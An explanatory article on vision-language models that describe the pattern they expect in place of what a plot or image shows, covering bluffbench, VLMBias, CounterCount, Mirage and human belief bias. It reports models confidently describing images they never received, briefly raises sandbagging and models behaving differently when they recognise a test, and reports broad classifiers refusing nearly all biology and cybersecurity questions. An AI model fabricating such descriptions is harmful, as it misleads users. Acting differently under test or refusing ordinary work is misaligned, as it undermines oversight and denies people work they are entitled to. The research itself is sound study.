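# When language models report what they expect instead of what a plot shows

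## What does it mean to report a prior instead of the evidence?

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. People use such models to read charts, and in some data-analysis assistants the model also writes and runs the plotting code, looks at the resulting plot and describes it to the user. Sometimes the description matches what anyone would expect of the data but contradicts the plot. A user who relies on that description then believes the data support an assumption when they contradict it.

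The best-known demonstration uses `mtcars`, a small table that ships with the programming language R. According to R Documentation's *Motor Trend Car Road Tests*, the table holds figures from a 1974 American car magazine for 32 cars, among them gross horsepower (`hp`) and miles per gallon (`mpg`). In the real figures the powerful cars travel fewer miles on a gallon. Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, altered one column before the model plotted anything. Both work at Posit, a company that makes data-science software. Their change was a single line of code:

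`mtcars$hp <- max(mtcars$hp) - mtcars$hp`

The line replaces each car's horsepower with the highest horsepower in the table minus that car's own. Three made-up cars show the effect.

| Car | True horsepower | Horsepower after the change | Miles per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 | 30 |
| B | 180 | 120 | 21 |
| C | 300 | 0 | 14 |

With the true figures, fuel economy drops from 30 to 14 as horsepower climbs from 100 to 300. The change subtracts each horsepower value from a constant, so the most efficient car now has the largest number in the horsepower column and the least efficient has zero. This reverses the order of the values but keeps their spacing, so the correlation changes sign and keeps its strength. The new scatterplot is a mirror image of the familiar one, and its upward trend is as easy to see as the downward trend was.

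In Posit's *bluffbench*, the test that grew out of this trick, the request is ordinary: "plot mpg vs hp in `mtcars` and tell me what you see." Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that there was "a strong negative correlation between horsepower and fuel efficiency." GPT-5 wrote that "as horsepower increases, miles per gallon generally decreases," and Gemini 2.5 Pro that "mpg tends to decrease." All three answers are true of the cars in the magazine but false of the plot. Those were leading models in 2025, and newer ones do much better. *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch and Altman, 2026) reports that the best score on altered famous datasets rose from 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

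### How a vision-language model takes in a chart

Most current models process a chart in three parts. The first, an image encoder, cuts the picture into small squares called patches, perhaps 16 pixels on a side, and turns each into a list of numbers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains that the encoder then combines information across patches, so that the numbers for one patch also reflect what surrounds it. This step matters for a scatterplot because a single patch holds only a dot or two, a bit of axis, part of a letter or blank paper, while a rising trend spans many patches.

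A connector, which is a small network, then converts the encoder's output into image tokens, in the same format the language model uses to represent words. The language model handles these alongside the tokens (words and pieces of words) of ordinary text. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a connector that combines each two-by-two block of features into one image token. Commercial systems divide pictures about as finely. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* divides a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels into 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches and bills them as 1,229 tokens. Anthropic counts one token for every 28 by 28 pixels, which would make the same picture 37 × 37 = 1,369 tokens. A plot therefore reaches the language model as over a thousand tokens, compared with a couple of dozen for the request about `mtcars`, so if the model neglects the picture, the reason is not a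 shortage of image tokens.

The language model, the third part, receives image tokens and text tokens in one stream and produces only text, one token at a time. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, write this down as a product of probabilities. With *v* for the image tokens, *x* for the text supplied to the model and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply:

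P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *v*, *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *v*, *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *v*, *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *v*, *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on the picture, the conversation and the reply so far, and nothing in the formula gives the picture precedence. Suppose the reply has reached "as horsepower increases, miles per gallon". Text about cars almost always continues with "decreases", but the image tokens ought to favour "increases". The model's choice depends on how much weight the trained network gives to each. An early choice also influences later ones, because an opening phrase such as "clear negative relationship" becomes part of the input for every word after it.

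The way these models are trained gives some reason to expect prior knowledge to override the image when the two conflict. The language model has usually learned a great deal about the world before it is trained on images. The Qwen Team, for example, started from a finished language model, trained only the connector at first, and then trained all the parts together. The usual training objective rewards a model for predicting the next text token, and *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that it includes no incentive to preserve the content of the image tokens. A model that correctly guesses a caption from its knowledge of the subject gets the same reward as one that uses the image. These facts about training make the error unsurprising, but they don't show where in the network it arises.

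### Where expectation gets in

In the car example, several cues can shape the model's expectation. The name `mtcars` identifies a table that probably appears very often in training data. The column names `hp` and `mpg` would suggest a falling trend even to a model that had never seen the table. The model types these names into its plotting code just before it receives the picture, and the whole exchange stays in the conversation while it writes the reply. The column names appear again as axis labels, so the image containing the contrary evidence also includes a reminder of what to expect.

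Posit's test separates some of these. One part uses famous tables with altered contents. Another uses invented data under suggestive names, so that a model has general beliefs to draw on but no memory of the particular table. One invented table, `students`, pairs weekly study hours with exam scores. The scores hover around 62 at every level of study except between 20 and 25 hours, where they jump by 28 points. Most people would instead predict a steady rise.

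Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed the high scorers in that band and added that more study went with "slightly better scores on average". The remark is defensible, although it looks like a return to the prior and Couch and Altman describe the data as having essentially no correlation. The band sits a little above the middle of the range of hours, and Posit's published recipe for the data gives an expected correlation of about 0.16. Testing for this error requires charts that contradict the expectation outright, as the reversed `mtcars` plot does, because answers are harder to grade when the chart only fails to support the expectation.

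Most of the difficulty disappears when the variable names aren't suggestive. In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, Altman and Couch (2026) gave three models tables called `df` with columns `x` and `y`, and the models described between 85% and 100% of the plots correctly. It is harder to tell how much the conversation history adds to the effect of the labels. Their June 2026 post reports that models could read the awkward plots reliably when they had no access to the conversation history and were told to ignore the axis labels. That test made both changes at once, so their effects can't be separated.

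### What the plot shows, what the model registers, what it says

The phrase "the model saw what it expected" conflates three things that can differ: the pattern in the plot, the information about that pattern in the model's internal processing, and the sentence the model produces. When a plot shows a rise, a model might write "falls" whether or not its internal processing carries the information that the line rises, and the user would read the same sentence either way. Finding out whether that information is present takes experiments, and the answer may differ between models.

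A *prior* is what a model or person expects before looking at the evidence. In these models it comes mostly from training. The *prior answer* is the one that expectation alone would favour. It is often true of the world, as with the cars, but it can also come from a widespread misconception.

A *conflict item* is a test item in which the chart or picture supports a different answer from the prior answer. For example, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy*, drew the planets as bubbles sized by diameter, swapped the values for Mars and Jupiter, and asked which of the two has the larger diameter. The chart supports Mars, while the prior answer is Jupiter. Without such a conflict, a correct answer is hard to interpret. If a bar chart shows a larger population for China than for South Korea and the model answers "China",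 it may have read the bars or ignored them. Lee and colleagues therefore judge each answer separately against the chart and against the facts.

A *counterfactual chart* is a chart redrawn from altered data so that the same question has a different correct answer. *Chartographer* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) produces them in bulk by converting existing charts into plotting code, changing the data, redrawing the charts and computing the new answers from the new data. The bubble chart and the reversed car plot are both counterfactual charts and conflict items, but many counterfactual charts are not conflict items, because altered data can be as believable as the original.

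A *faithful report* states what the chart shows, whether or not the speaker believes the chart is accurate. "What the chart shows" means the data as read from its axes and scales, which can differ from the first impression its shapes give.

A *prior override*, the error in the car example, is giving the prior answer on a conflict item although the model can read such a chart. Lee and colleagues note that "Jupiter" has two possible explanations. The model may have read the bubbles and preferred its knowledge, or it may have been unable to read them. They call both "factual override". Prior override is narrower and requires separate evidence of *chart-reading ability*, meaning how well the model reads a chart when its labels create no expectation about the answer. It does not require that the model registered the pattern in that instance.

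### Misreadings, deceptive charts and open disbelief

Many wrong answers about charts have nothing to do with priors. A model can mistake one line for another or misread the colours in the legend. Such errors should be spread across different answers, while errors caused by a prior overriding the chart should cluster on the expected answer. Jiang and colleagues provide a rough way to separate the two. They took charts that a model had answered correctly and asked the same question about altered versions. On charts from ChartMuseum, a demanding collection of real-world graphics, commercial models on average answered correctly 58% of the time, gave a new wrong answer 33% of the time and repeated the old answer 9% of the time. The repeated answers are the ones that may reflect a prior. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, named watching television as the longest-lasting "time waster" on an altered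 chart where that was no longer true, and supported its answer with observations that fitted the original better. But a repeated answer can also come from misreading, because an altered chart may look much like the original, or from guessing, which would match the prior half the time on a question with only two possible answers.

Models also make errors when the relevant detail is faint. Posit (2026) later tested models on realistic data faults, such as a few cholesterol values that lie exactly on a straight line because someone had filled them in by formula. The models mostly missed the faults but reported them consistently when the marks were slightly easier to see. Posit concludes that the models were limited by their visual perception, which is a different problem from the one in the car example.

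Deceptive charts do nearly the opposite of the `mtcars` trick, leaving the data alone and changing how they are drawn. Bars for the values 50 and 52 look almost equal on an axis that starts at zero. If the axis starts at 48, the bars stand 2 and 4 units high, and a 4% difference looks like a doubling. An inverted axis, with values increasing downwards, makes a growing series slope down the page. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Chart Deception*, tested ten models on eight such designs. They drew 800 charts with and without the misleading design, asked the same multiple-choice question about both versions, and counted a model as misled by a design if its answers shifted significantly between them. Inverted axes misled all ten models, distorted aspect ratios nine and truncated axes seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on inverted axes, pointing out the inversion in 79 of 100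 charts, though *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows the same model misreading an inverted axis and reporting a decrease where the data rise.

A model fooled by an inverted axis has relied too much on how the line looks. With the altered car data, the look of the points was a good guide, and the model's answer contradicted it. The remedies may also conflict. "Trust the picture over what you know" is sound advice for the car plot but could make matters worse on an inverted axis, where knowledge of the subject might have led the model to recheck the scale.

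A model can openly doubt a plot without making an error, as long as it reports what the plot shows. For example, it might reply, "the plot shows fuel economy rising with horsepower, which is surprising, so check the data". This reply describes the plot faithfully and raises a sensible suspicion, and an analyst who got it would probably find the altered column within minutes. *bluffbench* grades a reply against what an accurate description of the plot would contain, so a model that voices doubt can still be graded correct. Altman and Couch want a model either to revise its beliefs in light of a plot or to question whether the plot is correct.

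By 2026 models could report what a plot showed even when they expected something else, at least in a simple setting. Posit reversed the earlier test by asking the model to transform the data itself, then secretly restoring the original relationship before the plot appeared. The model had an unusually strong expectation because it had just made the change with its own code. Models described the plot accurately and reliably remarked that the data looked unmanipulated, so the user could see the contradiction and act on it.

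## How often do models describe the expected pattern?

The rise from 9% to 73% on altered famous datasets comes from *bluffbench*, a small test. Readers can easily read too much into its scores if they don't know how Posit built it.

### How bluffbench works

Setup code first runs in an R session, where it alters an existing table or creates a new one. The model then receives a one-sentence request and a single tool, `create_ggplot()`, which it uses to draw the plot it must describe. By default there is no system prompt (standing instructions from a developer that come before the user's message). The model has nothing else to distract it from the plot, and it isn't warned that the data may be odd.

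Eleven items, which Posit calls "mocked", use the altered versions of famous tables such as `mtcars`, `diamonds` and `iris`. Another thirteen, the "intuitive" items, use the invented data under suggestive names. For example, the table `doug_firs` has columns for the height and circumference of trees. Posit made the relationship between them a parabola, though people would expect the two to rise together. Couch and Altman gave each item to each model three times, so each model has 33 replies on mocked items and 39 on intuitive ones.

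A second language model grades the replies. According to Posit's documentation, it is always Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model did badly on the test itself, but comparing a reply with a written description is much easier than reading the plot.

The `diamonds` table lists each stone's weight in carats and its price, and in the real data heavier stones cost more. One mocked item inverts the prices so that small stones have high prices and large stones have low ones, which makes the points fall from left to right. Altman and Couch found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never reported that fall. Opus 4.5 described "a strong positive relationship between carat (diamond size) and price." The expectation that heavier stones cost more is about as strong as any in the test, because both common sense and years of tutorials written around this table support it.

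The study-hours item, in which exam scores jump between 20 and 25 hours, is harder to classify. Posit's code spreads 75 students evenly between 2 and 35 weekly hours and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 4 points to every score. About 11 students should fall in the band with the jump. Their scores get an extra 28 points, seven times the standard deviation of the noise, so they form a separate cloud well above the others.

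GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reported the cluster, and Gemini added that the students in it did better than those who studied even more, which rules out a steady rise. A model that failed the item might have described the expected steady rise or called the plot a shapeless cloud. bluffbench marks both as incorrect, so the share of incorrect replies is an upper bound on how often models report the expected pattern. The true rate is probably close to that bound on the mocked items, since the wrong replies that Posit quotes all state the familiar trend, but it could be well below it on the intuitive items.

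Some failures are unrelated to reading a plot. Gemini 3 Pro often plotted data it had made up instead of the table it had been given, so Altman and Couch don't treat its score as a measure of its abilities.

### The rise from 9% to 73%

In the first round, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored around 10% or lower on the mocked items. On the intuitive items they scored between 50% and 65%, compared with 67% to 85% on plots with meaningless names. Posit (2026) published mocked-item scores only for models that set a new high when they came out.

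| Model | Released | Correct on mocked items | Equivalent out of 33 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% | 11 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | March 2026 | 39% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% | 24 |

The last column assumes that the later runs also made three attempts at each item, which fits the percentages exactly. On this coarse scale, one reply separates the first two models, and Fable 5 leads Gemini 3.5 Flash by two. Attempts at the same item also tend to succeed or fail together, so the effective sample is smaller than 33. The rise from 9% to 73% is far too large to be noise, but models next to each other in the table could easily swap places on a rerun.

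Gemma 4 is a small model whose parameters Google publishes for anyone to run. It uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for any one token, yet it did at least as well as GPT-5.2, which suggests that the 2025 models' problem was not a lack of size. Claude Opus 4.8 also passed 50% in May 2026. Couch described it as a modest improvement over the Opus models tested before it, so that family seems to have improved in steps.

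Couch and Altman reported in June that recent models all score highly on the intuitive items. Those scores matter more for everyday work because analysts see surprising new data far more often than textbook tables that someone has tampered with. The record ends with Fable 5 and includes no model released after June 2026.

Fable 5's 73% needs a correction because another model wrote some of the replies. Anthropic used automatic filters, called classifiers, to screen each prompt for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 could answer flagged prompts in Fable 5's place. Almost all the mocked items that Fable 5 failed had triggered the biology filter and gone to Opus 4.8. A table of flower measurements such as `iris` may have been enough to trigger it. The filter was broad. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the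 testing company Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

Fable 5's score of 24 out of 33 includes answers from Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 gave eight of the nine wrong answers, Fable 5 made only one mistake, and its own accuracy was above 90% unless Opus 4.8 also wrote most of the correct answers. For someone choosing a tool, though, the combined score may be the fairer measure, since people who used Fable 5 also received Opus 4.8's answers. The scoring method can make a large difference. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI gave Fable 5 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 56% when every refusal counted as a failure.

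Couch and Altman have another concern about the rising scores. The test items and several articles about them are public, so newer models may have learned about both in training, and might recognise the test and behave differently than they would with a real user. They mention sandbagging, which usually means underperforming on purpose, but recognising this test seems more likely to raise a score, because a model that has learned about the `mtcars` trick would probably rely less on the expected pattern.

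A month later, Posit's staff found some evidence against that explanation. While designing a successor test, they tried the same kind of trick in longer, more realistic sessions, where they expected it to work better. It broadly failed to fool current models, which eased their fear that models had memorised the original set-up. In June they had warned that even the best models struggled with counterintuitive patterns in long, messy conversations. By July the remaining difficulty was with faint irregularities, on which the best models scored 16%.

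The best models of mid-2026 thus usually report a large reversal in a simple plot, but many users work with weaker models. Posit considers Fable 5 too expensive for most of its customers to use in every data-analysis conversation, and now expects to use bluffbench mainly to find the cheapest model that can do the job.

### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

Models make the same error with ordinary pictures, and there researchers have directly measured how often the wrong answer is the expected one. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) altered images of familiar subjects and asked models to count the altered part. Their test, VLMBias, has 1,392 images. To make the animal images, they had one model list 100 well-known species and another draw each from the side and then add a leg. They discarded poor or ambiguous pictures, which left 23 three-legged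 birds and 68 five-legged mammals. Other images show an Adidas-like logo with four stripes, a flag with an extra stripe, or a chessboard missing one piece.

The questions are neutral, such as "Count the legs of this animal." Earlier tests often put the expected answer in the question, so a wrong reply might have come from the wording. The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from the first half of 2025 or a little before. The table gives their average results.

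| Task | Correct | Gave the expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Legs on animals | 2% | 94% |
| Elements of car and shoe logos | 6% | 93% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9% | 89% |
| Pieces on chessboards | 26% | 68% |
| Rows and columns on game boards | 2% | 93% |
| Optical illusions | 51% | 49% |
| Shapes in one cell of a patterned grid | 22% | 43% |
| Average | 17.05% | 75.70% |

About 83% of all answers were wrong and 76% matched the expectation, so roughly nine errors in ten were the expected answer. The 83% slightly understates the error rate, because the illusion task includes unaltered illusions and asks yes-or-no questions, which guessing would get right half the time. On altered illusions alone, the models were right about 24% of the time, and using that figure would lower overall accuracy to about 13%. In the grid task, the expectation comes from the picture rather than from facts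 about the world, because one cell breaks a pattern that the neighbouring cells follow. Models still often gave the number that the pattern predicted.

All five models answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. This confirms that they knew the subjects, but it is weak evidence that they can count, because a model that recognises a puma can answer "four" without looking at its legs. As with charts, a model can also give the expected answer by miscounting, since most of the changes add or remove a single element. Missing one stripe on an American flag altered to have 14, for example, gives the expected 13. Miscounting can't explain much of the result for a bird with three legs, but it might for a Go board, which has many lines. People also found some of the images hard, scoring from about 45% to about 96% under a time limit.

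To test what triggers the expected answer, Vo and colleagues next removed the surroundings, for example by cropping the picture to the legs or the logo, and asked the same questions again. Accuracy rose by 21 points to 38%, and the share of expected answers fell by 41 points to 35%. About half of the expected answers that disappeared became correct, and the other half became different wrong answers. So familiar surroundings make models more likely to give the usual count, but models still often count incorrectly without them. In some cases, models may have given the expected answer because they couldn't count well, although a cropped picture may also be harder to interpret.

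When the researchers put the subject's name in the image as a title, such as "Adidas" on the four-striped shoe, accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points. A printed title plays a similar role to an axis label in a chart. The effect is small compared with that of the background, perhaps because the name adds little once a model has recognised the shoe.

Telling models to double-check their answers or to rely only on the image barely improved accuracy. On some of the questions, accuracy rose with longer reasoning to a peak of around 40%, then fell as reasoning grew longer still. o3 wrote no reasoning on 36% of questions, presumably because it treated tasks such as counting a dog's legs as too easy to need any.

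### Newer models and smaller counts

The models first tested in VLMBias are now old, but GPT-5 and Grok 4, which the researchers added later, did similarly badly. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They also tried to avoid difficult counting. Their test pairs 554 altered images with the ordinary versions, and most of the counts are small, such as a rabbit's four ears or a giraffe's five heads. Many changes add two or more parts, so a miscount is less likely to match the usual number. The researchers checked every pair by hand.

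Sixteen models, 14 of them with openly published parameters, chose from four possible answers. Their accuracy averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. They gave the usual count on 39.1% of the altered images and another wrong number on 11.4%, so the usual count made up 77% of the errors. The multiple-choice format made little difference, since models that wrote the number themselves were right 46.8% of the time.

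People scored 98.9% on ordinary images and 97.5% on altered ones, although they saw each image for only a few seconds. These scores use the majority vote of 25 people per image, which hides individual mistakes. One person would probably score somewhat lower, but the gap between people and models is far too wide for voting to explain.

The rise from 17% to 49.5% over a year isn't evidence of progress, because the two tests use different pictures and different sizes of change. Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones, where Google's open Gemma 4 31B scored 64.6% and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scored 62.1%. A high score on ordinary images evidently doesn't guarantee that a model is counting.

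Models gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when a part such as a dog's leg was missing, compared with 22% to 36% when there were extra parts. A missing leg is harder to notice than an extra tail because the viewer must know to look for the gap. The rate also varied by subject. It was 73% for altered insects and other bugs but only 9% for altered houses and similar buildings.

The two studies differ on the effect of model size. Vo and colleagues found that the larger versions of two open model families gave the expected answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones. Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger models counted altered parts more accurately in most families, though Gemma 3 followed the pattern from the earlier study. The earlier result may reflect how developers trained those particular models more than a general effect of size.

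Alzahrani and colleagues also replaced the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", but accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that recognising the subject in the picture triggers the usual count, which agrees with the large effect of backgrounds in VLMBias. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did a warning that some images were digitally altered. Allowing four of the models to reason before answering added 3.8 points on average. The main results come from models with reasoning switched off, but these gains are too small to suggest that the setting explains much of the failure.

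These scores contrast with the near-perfect reports that Fable 5 gave on altered plots at about the same time. No model has a published score on both tests, so the difference may partly reflect which models each group tested. The tasks also differ, because a scatterplot's direction is visible in every part of the plot, while an extra leg takes up a small area of an otherwise normal picture. A model that reports reversed trends correctly may therefore still miss a single odd value in an ordinary chart.

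### Describing an image that isn't there

Without an image, a model has only its expectations to go on. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models this way with 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories across medicine, science, art, geography and other fields. Questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" all refer to a picture, but the researchers attached none. They counted a reply as a mirage if it described visual details without expressing uncertainty or mentioning that the image was missing.

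The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that testers commonly add to such questions, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Some replies gave a car's number plate or an expiry date. Because the models had no picture, these replies are not cases of a prior overriding evidence. They do show that a detailed, confident description doesn't prove that a model used a picture, or even had one.

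The models did not always expect the most common case. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times about each of five kinds of missing medical image, including brain scans, heart traces and photographs of skin. "Normal" was a frequent answer, but the model named diseases more often in total, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Asking for a diagnosis apparently leads the model to expect a disease. Asking how two columns are related may similarly lead a model to expect a relationship.

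If an upload breaks, or a program drops the picture before it reaches the model, the user may get a plausible description instead of an error message and may not notice the failure. A data-analysis assistant that never receives a plot might well report the textbook trend, although the 200 questions didn't test that situation directly.

Good guesses also inflate scores on ordinary tests of image understanding. Across four models and six widely used benchmarks, models without the images kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with them. These ratios overstate the problem because random guessing also gets some answers right. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images with up to five options each, GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without the images and 61.5% with them, a ratio of 71%. Random guessing would get around 20% correct, about half of GPT-5.1's score without the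 images, and give a ratio of 33%.

When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for a best guess, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left the image out without saying so. They suspect that a model behaving as though it has an image draws on hidden regularities in the questions that it doesn't use when openly guessing. They acknowledge that they haven't examined the mechanism, and they don't claim that models never use images.

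Their study also comes close to measuring how often an image corrects a wrong expectation. The researchers removed every question from three benchmarks that any of three models had answered correctly without the picture. GPT-5.1, one of the three, had therefore answered all the remaining questions wrongly from the text alone. With the images, it got 67% of them right on MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, 41% on a set of expert medical questions, and 15% on MicroVQA, slightly below chance. Many of the MicroVQA questions, which use microscope images, may be too hard for it, but the low score is also consistent with the model often keeping the wrong answer suggested by the text after seeing the image.

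## Do people make the same error with graphs and arguments?

People's beliefs also affect how they read graphs and judge arguments. With graphs, beliefs usually skew people's readings without reversing them. In the experiment closest to the `mtcars` test, readers who expected a strong relationship overestimated the correlation by about 0.1, a far smaller error than mistaking a rise for a fall. The effect can be much larger with arguments. In one experiment, nearly everyone accepted a true conclusion that didn't follow from the premises.

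### How people read a graph

In 1998 the psychologists Patricia Carpenter and Priti Shah divided graph reading into three processes: picking out a visual pattern, such as points that climb to the right; working out what relationship between quantities the pattern shows; and connecting that relationship to the labels and to what the reader knows about the subject. With the altered car data, a reader would notice the climb, take it to mean that miles per gallon grow with horsepower, and realise that this is strange for cars. Carpenter and Shah recorded eye movements and found that readers look back and forth between the plotted lines and the labels instead of going through the processes once in a fixed order. Readers also spend much of their time on the labels.

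Eric Freedman and Shah extended the account in 2002 to give the reader's knowledge a larger role. In their model, familiar labels bring expectations to mind while the reader is still reading the display, and the reader settles on the interpretation that best fits both the display and those expectations. Expectations should therefore matter most when the display is hard to read or when the reader has to infer the relationship.

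Beliefs can also affect which part of a graph people look at. *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See?* (Xiong, Stokes and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study in which people viewed a graph of global temperatures. Liberals focused on the rising trend and conservatives on the line's overall flatness. In another study, people heard a story that explained one pattern in a chart and were then told to ignore the story. They still rated that pattern as more eye-catching than the others, and they expected people who had never heard the story to agree. Neither result is strictly a misreading, because a temperature line can have both a rising trend and flat stretches.

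### Judging a correlation with and without a belief

People tend to see too little correlation between two variables when they have no theory about them, and to expect too much when they do. Dennis Jennings, Teresa Amabile and Lee Ross compared the two situations in 1982. When participants judged how closely paired items went together, for example in lists of number pairs, they gave low estimates and reliably noticed only strong relationships. When they instead guessed how closely two familiar traits or habits go together, without seeing any data, their estimates were far higher than the correlations researchers had measured.

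In 1984, Lauren Alloy and Naomi Tabachnik reviewed studies of how people and animals judge whether two things vary together. They proposed that these judgements combine prior expectation with the evidence at hand, and that each has more influence when it is strong and the other is weak. They concluded that people tend to side with the expectation when the two conflict.

Xiong and colleagues measured that pull by showing the same people the same plots with and without meaningful labels. Participants first practised estimating correlations, then saw four scatterplots whose axes were labelled only "X" and "Y". Two plots had a correlation of 0.4 and two had 0.6, and participants estimated each one on a slider from 0 to 1. After an unrelated task, they saw the same four plots with real labels. One plot related gun ownership to violent crime, and another related environmental regulations to air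 quality. The other two used pairs that few people would connect, such as the number of lawyers and annual rainfall. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they believed that the two variables in each pair rise together. One group of 295 people gave these ratings at the end, and another group of 300 gave them before estimating any correlations.

For each extra point of belief, people's estimates for the labelled plot rose by about 0.02 relative to their own estimates for the X and Y version, or about 0.14 over the full scale from 1 to 7. Xiong and colleagues summarise the effect as about 0.1 too high for believers and 0.1 too low for disbelievers, which is slightly more than the slope implies. A separate group of 153 people saw X and Y both times, and their second estimates differed significantly from those for the labelled plots, so the passage of time doesn't explain the shift.

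Disbelief seems to have changed people's estimates more than belief did. In the group that gave its ratings first, real labels raised the average estimate for two plots by less than 0.03 and lowered it for the other two by about 0.07 and 0.12. The effect of belief on the estimates was similar for politically charged and absurd topics.

This experiment could not have detected anyone misreading a rise as a fall, because every plot had a positive correlation and the slider did not go below zero. At a correlation of 0.4 or 0.6, the points also form a fairly loose cloud, so people can reasonably disagree about how strong the correlation is. The altered car plot leaves much less room for such disagreement.

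Xiong and colleagues claim only that beliefs changed what people reported, not necessarily what they saw. People may have given more weight to the points that suited their belief. Or they may have had a range of plausible values in mind and chosen from the end they expected. To separate these possibilities, the researchers suggest asking people which of two plots has the stronger correlation, which doesn't require them to choose a number.

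The plots also changed some beliefs. People who saw the plots before rating the link between the number of trees and the number of people whose names start with "T" gave it 2.2 on average, while those who rated it before seeing the plots gave it 1.4. Ratings for guns and air quality hardly differed between the two groups. Karduni, Markant and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgement*, likewise found that people changed their beliefs less when a scatterplot contradicted them.

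A hypothesis can also stop people from looking at all. In 2020 the biologists Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher gave students invented data on body mass index and daily steps for men and women. A plot of the two variables showed a waving gorilla. Some students had specific hypotheses to test, while others only had to say what they concluded from the data. The odds of finding the gorilla were nearly five times as high for the students without hypotheses, although there were only 33 students in the study. The students had to make the plot themselves, so any who went straight to the statistical tests might never have seen the gorilla. The study is therefore better evidence about failing to explore data than about misdescribing a plot.

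### When a true conclusion doesn't follow

Arguments allow a cleaner test than scatterplots because logic determines which answer is right. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, even if the premises are actually false. *Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument or piece of evidence by whether its conclusion is believable.

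In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) varied the validity and believability of conclusions independently. They gave each of 24 students one problem for each combination, set in a short prose passage, and told them to assume everything in the passage was true. The students then said whether the conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows one set of examples, lightly reworded, and the share of students who accepted each kind of conclusion.

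| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. **92%** | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. **46%** |
| Invalid | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. **92%** | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. **8%** |

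The invalid argument with a believable conclusion is the easiest to get wrong. Its conclusion, that some addictive things are not cigarettes, is true, since coffee is addictive. But it doesn't follow from the premises, which could still be true if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette. The valid argument's conclusion, that some cigarettes are not addictive, sounds false but does follow, because if nothing addictive is cheap, the cheap cigarettes can't be addictive.

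Students accepted 92% of believable conclusions, whether or not the argument was valid. They accepted 46% of unbelievable conclusions when the argument was valid and 8% when it was invalid. Believability therefore raised acceptance by 46 percentage points for valid arguments and 84 points for invalid ones. Psychologists call this an interaction because the effect of belief depends on validity.

Evans and colleagues repeated the experiment with 64 students, some of whom saw the premises without the surrounding prose, and then with 32 students whose instructions put more stress on logical necessity. Students in these experiments accepted invalid but believable conclusions 66% and 67% of the time, down from an unusually high 92% in the first. But the bias remained in all three experiments. When logic and belief disagreed, students answered correctly 27% of the time in the first experiment, 48%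 in the second and 43% in the third. When the two agreed, they were right at least 87% of the time.

Some of the students thought aloud as they worked. When an argument was valid but its conclusion was unbelievable, 70% of those who mentioned only the conclusion wrongly rejected the argument, compared with 30% of those who worked from the premises to the conclusion. When an argument was invalid but its conclusion was believable, 73% and 54% of these groups wrongly accepted it. Starting from the premises evidently helped, but it didn't remove the bias. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that some of what the students said may have been justification after the fact.

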